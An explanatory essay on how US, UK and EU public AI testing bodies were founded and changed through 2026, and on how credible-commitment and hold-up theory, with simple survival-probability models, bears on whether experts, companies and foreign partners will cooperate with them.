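# Credible Commitment and the Durability of Public AI Oversight Institutions

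## Public AI oversight bodies and what they depend on

A public AI oversight body is a government organization that examines the most capable AI systems and reports its findings to officials, to the companies that built the systems, and sometimes to the public. The first two appeared in late 2023, when Britain and then the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute. Governments can found such a body quickly. The US vice president announced the American one within days of the executive order that led to it. Making it useful takes years and depends on people the government cannot simply order to help. Specialists have to leave better-paid jobs to join it, companies have to give it access to their unreleased models, and foreign governments have to plan their own work around its results. A president or minister who can create an office on their own authority can often close it the same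 way, so all three groups must guess whether the body will still exist, and still do the same work, by the time their effort produces results.

Public AI oversight bodies mainly test models. Evaluators examine a new model, often before its release, to try to find out how much it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it could copy itself and keep running without human control. They may test it again after release. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) how the staff also wanted to turn testing into a science. Companies were inventing their own exercises, calling them red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), and publishing the results as proof of responsibility, with no common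 method that others could repeat. The institute worked on tests that others could replicate, spread those methods at home and abroad, and gave policymakers information, but it wrote no binding rules. Reich recalled a worry that people would mistake a completed test for a safety certificate, when the staff had checked only a narrow set of dangers.

Public AI oversight bodies need people who understand how large models behave and, for example, which answers would help someone trying to build a weapon. Companies pay such people more than governments do. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made that point to a House committee in July 2026 and said the US center could use more resources.

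Testing also requires access to the models. The American and British bodies have no regulatory powers, so they see a model before release only if its developer agrees. The terms of access matter because the version ordinary users get has safeguards that make it refuse many dangerous requests. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Developers therefore often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American body's parent agency.

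Public AI oversight bodies depend on foreign partners because many of the leading developers are American, while their products are used nearly everywhere. A government that cannot test every model itself can use another's results, provided the two test in comparable ways. The US and UK bodies have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In November 2024, the US institute also helped launch an International Network of AI Safety Institutes with ten founding members, including the European Union.

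### The US center from 2023 to 2026

Before the US institute existed, Biden administration officials had persuaded leading developers to promise early access to new models for testing, which someone then had to carry out. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute a few days later at the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Congress had neither authorized nor funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich called "couch change" in its existing budget. Elizabeth Kelly came from the White House to be director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI, arrived in April to run the technical side. Reich, on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government, started the same day and was, by his own reckoning, roughly the fifth hire.

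Reich left on 17 January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office, partly because he did not know what would become of the organization. Kelly also left, but as far as Reich knew, most of the Biden-era staff were still there by March and no company had withdrawn from the testing arrangements.

In June 2025 the new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He promised innovators relief from the old standards. The institute had never set binding standards, and it continued testing under its new name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released.

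In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on how far along he was. Sources told Mitchell, who writes for the conservative Daily Signal, that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Transformer reported that he was four days into the job, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, gave the same figure in an August letter to Lutnick. MeriTalk, a trade publication, cited a Washington Post report that Burns was dropped because the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic, which was then at odds with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

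On 5 May, the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before and after release. It was then led by Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Six days later, the announcement was gone from the website of the center's parent department. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link led first to an error message and later to the center's own site, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Deleting the page did not by itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said that the testing continued.

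The center's public reports stopped after administration officials told it in June to pause publication of its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center still played some part behind the scenes. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the center and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected Anthropic's first round of fixes before the company's restricted models returned on 1 July. Transformer, however, judged that the center's evaluations had carried little weight in the affair.

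Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, although its April statement had presented him as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the center's condition in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

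By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name fits the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. A change in who directs the staff probably matters more. In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to the summary in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's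 leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources, and the exact arrangement remains unclear.

### The UK institute and the EU AI Office

Britain announced its institute shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, so it is slightly the older of the two, and it was also the first to change its name. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the department. Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse and instructed the institute to take a leading role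 in testing open and closed models from any country.

In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the new name as a better fit for what the staff had always done and promised to share their research with allies. As a minister, he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as continuity, but Reich, an observer in California with no stake in the matter, also saw little in it beyond branding.

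The UK institute has more than three times the staff of the US center, by Transformer's count, and a far larger budget. The Associated Press put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer gave the UK almost six times the center's funding, but it counted $15 million for the center, adding half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund that covers two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the loan. Because the loan covers only two years, $10 million is the safer estimate of what the center can count on in three years' time.

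Some of the difference between the UK institute and the US center appears in their results. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This comparison may somewhat understate the US center's work, since its agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, and those findings would not appear in public documents. The UK institute's staff also have better connections in government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

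The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine. Reich classes the office's work as the familiar kind of governance that relies on the state's power to compel. Such powers make a body less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it still needs people who can understand what the companies hand over.

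### Abolition, starvation and redirection

Outsiders have to fear a reversal, in which a government closes a body, removes its money, staff or powers, or redirects it away from the work others relied on. Abolition is the clearest case, and so far neither the American nor the British government has abolished its body. Reich worried in early 2025 that the incoming administration would cut the US institute. By mid-2026, Transformer saw no threat to the center's existence but criticized the administration for sidelining it.

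Starvation leaves an office open but takes away what it needs to function, sometimes unintentionally. In March 2025, Reich feared more specifically that the government's mass dismissals of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection, would accidentally cripple the institute. They could easily have done so, since almost everyone there was a recent hire, but that had not happened when he spoke. The center's current problems are slower: staff departures, a leadership vacancy since July, a loan that covers only two years, and a budget that even the president's science adviser thinks could be bigger. How much of this counts as reversal is debatable, since the center started with very little money and has never had much to lose.

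Redirection has gone furthest. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed this gave a new group work the center was already doing. Later that month, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross in support of the NSA's involvement, but asked them to keep the center working alongside the agency and to let the center publish where possible. Budd argued that its published evaluations had been useful, for instance in warning American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna's letter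 in August also addressed the loss of the center's findings, in this case those on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The harm depends on what one wanted from the center. A company that submits a model for private testing loses little when the public reports stop, and may even be relieved. Independent researchers and foreign governments with no separate channel for the results lose nearly everything the center offered them. The effect of the new line to the White House is harder to classify. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, in which case the move would make starvation less likely and redirection more likely. The 2025 name changes are weak evidence by comparison, since both bodies continued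 testing afterward.

Officials can also redirect a body with little notice or formality. The executive branch made every change to the US center between April and November 2026 without a vote in Congress, which is part of the case for the bills that would write the center's duties into statute. The center's reports were one of the few ways for outsiders to see what it was doing. Since June, outsiders have had to rely on leaks, letters and anonymous interviews to judge how much of the old work continues.

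## What makes a government's commitment credible

A credible commitment is a promise that other people have reason to expect the promiser to keep, because breaking it later will be impossible or against the promiser's interests. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. Schelling wrote mainly about bargaining, where people can sometimes gain by giving up options. For example, a buyer may want a house for $16,000 but be willing to pay up to $20,000. If the seller knows this, the seller has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is a final offer. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, he would be better off walking away from a higher price. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

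The bet works only if the seller knows about it, and it fails if the seller can find the third person and pay them a small sum to cancel it. A minister's written guarantee to an AI company is similarly weak if the minister can withdraw it with another letter.

A promise restricts the promiser's choices for the partner's benefit. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners would have no protection if it cheated them.

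### A promise in two steps

Suppose a ministry asks a company to submit an unreleased model for testing, and promises to use the results only to help the company fix the model's weaknesses. The company decides first. If it refuses, both sides get 0. If it submits the model and the ministry keeps its word, each side gains 2, because the company learns about dangerous flaws and the ministry learns what is coming. If the company submits the model and the ministry then uses the results against it, perhaps to win a dispute over a government contract, the ministry gains 3 and the company loses 3. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters much.)

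The outcome can be predicted by working backward from the ministry's final choice. Once the ministry has the results, it gets 3 if it breaks its promise and 2 if it keeps it, so it breaks the promise. The company can foresee this. It would lose 3 by sharing its model and get 0 by withholding it, so it withholds the model. Both sides get 0, although both would have preferred the outcome in which each got 2.

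The ministry can change these payoffs by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise, but not by repeating the promise more warmly. If a court award or an angry parliament would reduce its payoff from cheating by 2, the ministry would get only 1 by cheating and 2 by keeping its word. The company can then safely submit its model, so the ministry is better off for having accepted the penalty, which it never incurs.

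Schelling described a closely related game in which both players prefer cooperation but whoever chooses second has a reason to cheat. According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009), most game theorists in the 1950s worked with simplified models that left out the order of moves, but that order is what undermines the promise here. Reinhard Selten, who helped develop the later theory of sequential games, credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make a firm commitment.

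### The same government and the next one

A well-meaning ministry can have the same problem as the seemingly greedy one in this game. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that even a government with a fixed goal that everyone shares, and full knowledge of what its policies will do, can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when a decision-maker announces it stops being best for the same decision-maker once others have acted on it.

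Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather have no houses there, so it says it won't build levees to protect any. But once houses are there, protecting them makes sense. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same issue. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but if the government allowed this every time, there would soon be fewer inventions.

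Kydland and Prescott also put the argument into a two-period model. Social welfare, S, depends on what the government does in each period (π₁ and π₂) and on what private people do (x₁ and x₂). The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond to policy, and in the first period they already have the second period's policy in mind. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled, and so it leaves out this term:

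∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the bracket measures how strongly people's early decisions respond to the later policy. The bracket measures how much those early decisions affect welfare, directly and through what people do afterward. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by deciding as it goes along.

A company decides whether to give a testing body its model before it sees what the government does with the results. Its expectations about this probably affect the decision strongly in the United States and Britain, where companies submit their models voluntarily. They should matter less with the EU AI Office, which can fine a company for refusing, although even there a company can choose how helpful to be.

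Suppose a company submits a model with its safeguards removed, and the testers find that it can break into hospital networks. The ministry promised to keep the findings private, but it now has a good reason to publish them or pass them to a regulator who will delay the release. Its aims haven't changed, and publication might be the right decision in this case, but the next company will think harder about what it shares. With worse motives, the ministry could threaten publication to get concessions the company never agreed to. Economists call this hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk investment to change the terms of a deal after the fact.

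Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why people complain about a government when it is greedy or when citizens want different things. Kydland and Prescott's result is surprising because trouble arises without any such conflict. The more familiar problem is turnover risk, the chance that a later government with different aims undoes what an earlier one built. A president who founds an AI institute may sincerely promise to maintain it, and might keep it open for twenty years if the voters allowed. The next president never made that promise, gets no credit for the institute, and may have campaigned against it, and so could close it without anyone having changed their mind.

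*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) quotes the political scientist Terry Moe on both problems in parliamentary systems. A ruling party can make a deal with its supporters and break it the next day, and it can't stop a later government from destroying what they agreed.

The risk of political turnover does harm before any change occurs, even if none ever does. Uncertainty about the next administration helped drive Reich out of the US institute, which continued testing after he left. Kydland and Prescott observed more generally that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations of future policy.

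A remedy for time inconsistency may do little to protect a commitment when the government changes. A ministry that wants access to more models next year has some reason to keep its word this year, and a rule that kept test results from its contract negotiators would remove much of the temptation to use them in bargaining. Neither the incentive nor the rule would restrain a successor who doesn't want the models. Outsiders need some assurance that a successor will be unable to close the oversight body, or will face consequences for doing so.

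It can be hard to tell why a government changed a policy. The order to pause the US center's public reports came soon after its new testing agreements, with no election in between. The same officials may have come to see publication differently once they had the results, or other officials with different aims may have gained influence over the center. A company or foreign government watching from outside couldn't tell which had happened, and would have had reason to be cautious either way.

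### Keeping a promise by choice or by constraint

In 1991, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two ways a commitment can be credible, which the economic historian Douglass North restates in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*. A commitment has motivational credibility if the promiser will still want to keep it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if the promiser will have no choice, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

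Sánchez-Cuenca objects that the motivational kind isn't commitment at all, since people don't need to bind themselves to do what they will want to do anyway. This seems right about a minister who happens to like the institute this year. But people can also arrange to want something later by attaching a penalty to the alternative. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Credible Commitments* (2014), list changing one's future payoffs as a way to commit, alongside reducing one's freedom of action. The penalty in the two-step game changed the ministry's payoffs, so it could still cheat but no longer gained by it. Companies and staff mostly care whether the promise will hold, so it makes sense to count both kinds, though they fail differently. A commitment based on motives weakens when the motives change or someone else takes office, while one based on constraint lasts until somebody finds a way around the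 rule.

The classic argument that institutions can constrain a government concerns the debts of English kings. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) argues that the fear of losing future loans was not enough to make a king repay, because kings most needed cash during wars, and a king fighting for survival cares little about future loans. The Stuart kings gave lenders reason to worry about repayment. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal. The lenders then got no interest for several years, and did not get their principal back until 1628.

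In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and changed the rules so that the monarch needed its consent to alter the terms of a loan. Parliament, which represented the wealthy, had become what political scientists call a veto player, a body whose agreement is needed to change policy. The Crown also lost its power to dismiss judges at will, and Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as evidence that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

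Even in North and Weingast's account, constraint was only part of the explanation. Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax to run the government, so the king had less need to default. It had also removed two kings within living memory, and a third could expect to be removed if he ignored the new arrangements. They call the settlement self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties had reasons to stick to it. In Shepsle's terms, the new rules worked partly by changing what the king wanted.

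The main historical objection is that lenders don't seem to have been very reassured. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property weaker protection. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run.

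These findings are compatible with the growth in debt. Lenders supplied far more money but charged high rates for it, and a government that borrows heavily for a war may pay such rates however well it keeps its promises. The political scientist Gary Cox (2012) similarly separates the outcomes that changed at the Revolution, including access to credit, from the many that show no sharp break. North and Weingast's broad claim is probably right in a weaker form, that the new institutions made large-scale borrowing possible but lenders came to trust the government slowly. This suggests that a new statute on AI testing might not reassure companies within a year, since they could reasonably wait to see whether a government that disliked the statute obeyed it.

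### Reputation, announcements, capacity and entrenchment

A reputation is what others expect of someone based on past behavior. Reputation can support a commitment, and North and Weingast treat institutions as a supplement to it, most useful when immediate pressures make a ruler stop caring about the future. Schelling explains how two parties can build trust from nothing. If each agrees to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, each may hope to cheat after the other has paid. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment. A company could build trust in a ministry in much the same way, by submitting an older model before a new one.

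Reputation makes a commitment less credible when the people who earned the trust aren't the ones making the decision. Companies could learn from the US center's past evaluations how its staff handled a model, but much less about the officials above the center, who paused its reports. Schelling also notes that people can stake their reputation on a promise only if others can see both what they promised and what they did. Secret testing under private agreements therefore puts less of a government's reputation at stake.

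An announcement alone is even weaker. The Commerce Department presented Chris Fall as the US center's next director and later called the appointment temporary, with no obvious consequences for the department. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* argues that a promise about economic policy isn't credible unless later policymakers would face consequences for breaking it.

A statute may not be enough to make a commitment credible either. Sánchez-Cuenca describes the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a 1985 American law that was supposed to balance the federal budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted some crucial programs from the start and changed the schedule of cuts in 1987, and the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

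A government that lacks money or skill can produce the same disappointing result as one that breaks its promises, but for a different reason. The economist Milton Friedman had earlier argued for fixed policy rules on the ground that governments don't know how large the effects of their actions will be or when they will come. In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the government knows both and still fails. If the US center misses a flaw because it has too few testers, a bigger budget might help, but a binding promise wouldn't. More skill could even make the commitment problem worse, since better testers find more information that a government might later use against the company.

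Entrenchment means making a decision harder to undo than it was to make. Governments can use it to support a commitment or for other purposes. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a religious government that writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution. It has no wish to allow Sunday shopping itself, so it is only binding its successors. Another government writes in a ban on subsidies to state-owned companies so that those companies will stop expecting it to rescue them. Both bans are equally entrenched, but only the second restrains the government that wrote it from doing something it would otherwise be inclined to do.

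Entrenchment is also hard to achieve because, as Sánchez-Cuenca observes, whatever makes a rule hard to repeal usually makes it hard to pass. The US institute was quick to set up and easy to alter partly because neither step needed a vote in Congress. Even an entrenched rule is not completely secure, because people can stop obeying it.

A government's commitment can therefore be credible without legal protection. Suppose a testing institute exists only because a minister decided it should, but voters, companies and security agencies all value it. The minister could close it tomorrow, but the public would notice and the political damage would be severe, so the institute may be fairly safe from closure for as long as it stays popular. It is less safe from redirection. Moving half the testers to other work would do the government little political damage, because few people would notice.

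An institute can have a statute behind it and a director whom nobody can dismiss without cause, yet have no budget. American law allows this because Congress can authorize a program and suggest a sum for it without appropriating any money. Outsiders can be confident that the institute will exist next year, but this is of little use to a company that wants its model tested. If the institute used to test models and Congress cut its funding to stop it, the government has gone back on something that others relied on. If it never had any money, nobody had a reason to rely on it, and the problem is a lack of capacity. For companies, staff and foreign partners, the figure that matters is the survival probability, the chance that a body working this year will still do the same work next year. A law that protects only the body's existence may hardly raise that probability.

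## How expected lifespan changes the decision to cooperate

The survival probability needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on what participants give up. Experts, companies and foreign governments make most of their sacrifices at the start, while the benefits come year by year and stop if the body closes. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show how the two compare.

Suppose a participant loses c once, on joining, and gains a benefit b each year the body survives. Both are measured against the participant's next best option, so an expert's b is the extra value of a year at the body over a year in another job. The body has the same probability, s, of surviving each year. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit of 1 received a year from now.

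The first year's benefit is certain and worth b. The second year's is worth dsb today, because it comes a year later and only if the body survives. The third year's is worth (ds)²b, and so on. The value of joining, V, is the sum:

V = b + dsb + (ds)²b + …

If the body survives its first year, the participant faces the same prospects as at the start. Everything after the first term is therefore worth ds times V, so V = b + dsV, which gives:

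V = b / (1 − ds)

Joining is worthwhile if V is greater than c. Let d be 0.95, so that a benefit a year away is worth 5 percent less than the same benefit today, and let c be 8b, or eight years' benefit.

| Survival probability (s) | Expected working life | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 years | 3.5b |
| 0.85 | 7 years | 5.2b |
| 0.92 | 13 years | 8b |
| 0.98 | 50 years | 14.5b |

The participant breaks even when s is about 0.92, which gives an expected life of 1/(1 − s), or roughly 13 years. This is more than eight because later benefits count for less. A few very long lives pull this average up, and a body with these odds has about an even chance of closing within eight or nine years.

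The value of joining rises slowly at first and then steeply as s increases. Raising s from 0.75 to 0.81 adds less than 1b, while raising it from 0.92 to 0.98 adds about 6.5b. A reform that makes a fragile body slightly more durable may therefore change nobody's decision.

Economists have found much the same effect in business investment. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, considered firms deciding whether to invest after an economic reform that the government might reverse. The risk of reversal acts like a yearly tax on investment, equal to the chance of reversal that year multiplied by the sunk costs of moving in and out. If those costs come to three-quarters of the capital, a 10 percent chance of reversal takes 7.5 percentage points off the yearly return. Rodrik put that loss at two to three times a reasonable real interest rate. Even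 investors who don't mind risk would need that much extra return to invest, and cautious ones would want more.

Expected repeal may explain why some real reforms achieved little. *Capital Tax Reforms with Policy Uncertainty* (Ábrahám, Brendler and Cárceles-Poveda) models the 2003 American cut in taxes on dividends and capital gains, which had no statistically significant effect on investment. The model can reproduce that result if firms see some chance of repeal each period. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since others could fit the same facts.

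### Relationship-specific investment and hold-up

The cost c includes only what a participant can't get back. An expert's general knowledge of language models is useful to many employers, but a year spent learning one agency's classified procedures is useful mainly to that agency. That year of learning is a relationship-specific investment, meaning effort or money that loses most of its value if one particular partner withdraws.

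A company may be able to choose among several evaluators at first, but after it has spent months fitting its systems to one evaluator's requirements, that evaluator may be its only practical option. This change, which Williamson calls the Fundamental Transformation in *Economics of governance*, makes hold-up possible.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the press's owner $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 a day paying for it, and so just breaks even. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can threaten to leave unless the owner drops the price to just over $3,500, the most any other customer would pay. The owner does better to accept, despite losing nearly $2,000 a day.

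The owner can also demand more money from the publisher by threatening to take the press away, since a newspaper can't wait for another one. A court might eventually rule against the owner, but the delay would hurt the newspaper long before then. The threat can come from either side in AI testing too, since a company could threaten to withdraw a model after the testers had spent months building tools for it.

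People who expect this invest less. Klein and colleagues expect them to avoid commitments that would lock them in and to pay for backup facilities they wouldn't otherwise need. They mention politically unstable countries as an obvious case. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) adds that without credible commitments people replace specific investments with generic ones, and some deals never happen. A testing body might therefore formally keep all its partners but get only the help that takes them little money or effort.

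A short expected life also gives the government more reason to cheat. Williamson's rule in the earlier lecture is that one side will abandon the spirit of a deal when the gain from doing so exceeds the discounted value of continuing the relationship. Suppose a ministry gains 1 from each year of cooperation. Cooperation after the current year is then worth ds/(1 − ds), which is about 13.5 when s is 0.98 but only 2.5 when s is 0.75. A ministry that could gain 5 by misusing a company's test results would keep cooperating in the first case and misuse them in the second. A short expected life therefore gives the company two reasons to stay away, since it expects fewer years of benefit and worse treatment during them.

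An announced closing date could be especially damaging. Klein and colleagues note that when both sides know which period will be the last, nothing deters cheating in it. Neither side will trust the other in that period, so the period before it effectively becomes the last, and trust unravels back to the start. Cheating is less likely if the cheater has a reputation to protect elsewhere. For example, a commerce department that expects to close its testing center will still want companies to trust its other offices.

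### Higher pay and shorter commitments

A government that can't promise that an oversight institution will last can offer more money for cooperation. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) argues that a supplier who makes an investment specific to one buyer charges more without protection against that buyer's withdrawal. He applies this to a remote mining town where workers have to build their own houses, which would be hard to sell if the mine let them go. The workers would want a signing bonus or higher wages unless the company promised to buy the houses back or offered other protection, such as severance pay.

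In the model, when s is 0.75 the participant needs a yearly benefit 2.3 times as large to cover a cost of 8b. A signing bonus of about 4.5b would do the same, as would a severance payment of about 5.5b when the body closes. The severance payment has to be larger because it comes later. The government pays severance only if it closes the body, so promising it may also raise s. But participants must trust a later government to pay, and a government that redirects the body without formally closing it might argue that it owes them nothing.

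The other approach is to reduce the investment that participants can't recover. Williamson observes that mobile homes eased the mining town's problem because workers could take them when they left. Participants in AI testing can also use common software, or keep a job open elsewhere, as Reich did when he went to the US institute on loan from Stanford.

The body's long-term prospects hardly matter to a participant making a short commitment. A two-year engagement is worth 1.9b when s is 0.98 and 1.7b when s is 0.75. But the participant will accept only if joining costs less than that. Someone who sinks 8b based on a two-year contract is still open to hold-up at renewal, which is why Klein and colleagues say a short contract alone doesn't solve the problem.

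Flexibility also tends to reduce performance. Williamson notes in his Nobel lecture that a buyer and seller can redesign a product to need fewer specific investments, but the product usually performs less well. A series of two-year visitors could run established tests well. They would probably be worse at work that takes five years to produce results, such as developing a new science of testing, and longevity is hardest to replace for this kind of work.

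### When survival depends on who joins

So far we have treated s as outside the participants' control, but in practice their participation affects it. A testing body with good staff and many partners produces results that officials use, and it has supporters who will object if someone tries to close it. A body with few staff and partners is easy to close. Rodrik makes the same point about economic reforms, where exporters who have invested because of a reform lobby to keep it.

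Suppose s rises in a straight line from 0.75 if nobody joins to 0.98 if everyone does. If p is the share who join, then

s = 0.75 + 0.23p

If everyone expects nobody to join, they expect s to be 0.75. Joining is then worth 3.5b but means giving up 8b, so nobody joins and the body is as fragile as they expected. If everyone expects full participation, they expect s to be 0.98. Joining is then worth 14.5b, which is more than the 8b given up, so everyone joins and the body is as secure as they expected.

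Joining breaks even when s is about 0.92, which requires p to be about 0.74. This is the tipping point, so people join if they expect more than about 74 percent of the others to join, and stay out if they expect fewer. An oversight body could therefore fail even if the government fully intended to keep it, because participants' doubts would leave it without the support it needed to survive. They would all have been better off if everyone had joined, but staying out would have been each person's best choice given what they expected of the others.

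Economists used models of this kind to explain why privatization was slow in Eastern Europe. Laban and Wolf (1993), in *Large-Scale Privatization in Transition Economies*, assumed that voters might turn against painful reforms if too few people took part. Their model could end in a trap with no privatization or in full privatization, depending on whether participation reached a critical mass. *After the Big Bang* (2004) has a harsher version, in which people who strip assets from companies have reason to oppose the rule of law, and their opposition makes honest investment riskier for everyone else. A company that refuses testing might likewise lobby to close the testing body rather than merely fail to defend it, especially if a good test result gave its competitors an advantage.

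The straight line suits a large group in which no single decision matters much, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. If five equally important companies were the only participants, each would raise s by nearly five points. A company would gain by joining if it expected at least three of the other four to join. A large developer might also persuade others to join by announcing its own decision first, when a small one couldn't.

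### Raising the floor

Suppose something like a statute or a guaranteed budget raises the lower figure from 0.75 to 0.85 and leaves the upper one at 0.98. The equation becomes s = 0.85 + 0.13p, and the tipping point falls from 74 to about 55 percent. The body can then succeed even if a large minority seem likely to stay out.

Even with the device, everyone may still refuse to join. If nobody else joins, joining is worth 5.2b, up from 3.5b but still less than 8b. The floor would have to reach about 0.92 to make joining worthwhile regardless of what others do. The device also adds nothing once everyone has joined, since s is 0.98 with or without it. Similarly, *Privatization in Eastern Europe* argues that giving citizens free shares could make privatization irreversible without fully solving the coordination problem, and could leave people worse off in some cases.

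A higher floor can still make the good outcome much more likely. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) study decisions like this one when each person has slightly different and imperfect information about underlying conditions. Here, those conditions might be how much the government values the body. In their basic case, where many people all face the same payoffs, only one outcome remains, and each person acts as if the share of others who join were equally likely to be anything from zero to one.

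Averaged over all those shares, the value of joining is about 6.5b with the floor at 0.75, so people refuse, and about 8.3b with the floor at 0.85, so they join. The switch comes at a floor of about 0.84. A device can therefore matter a great deal without making failure impossible. These figures shouldn't be treated as a forecast, though, because the margin is thin and the result depends on some conditions being so good or so bad that people would ignore what others did.

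A government could also change expectations directly by guaranteeing early participants against loss. In Laban and Wolf's model, subsidies or minimum-income guarantees can each produce the good outcome, although the need to finance them may cancel the benefit. A guarantee that pays only if too few people join would cost nothing if it persuaded enough people to join, but would be expensive otherwise. A body already short of money may not be able to offer a convincing one.

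### How the assumptions affect the result

Participants act on their own estimate of a body's survival probability, which may be wrong. The American and British bodies are both about three years old, but that is weak evidence of how long they will last. A body with an annual survival probability of 0.90 has a 73 percent chance of lasting three years, and one with 0.95 has an 86 percent chance. Yet joining the first is worth 6.9b, which is less than the 8b cost, while joining the second is worth 10.3b, which is more. Older agencies have longer records, but they may not be a good guide to how long AI testing bodies will last.

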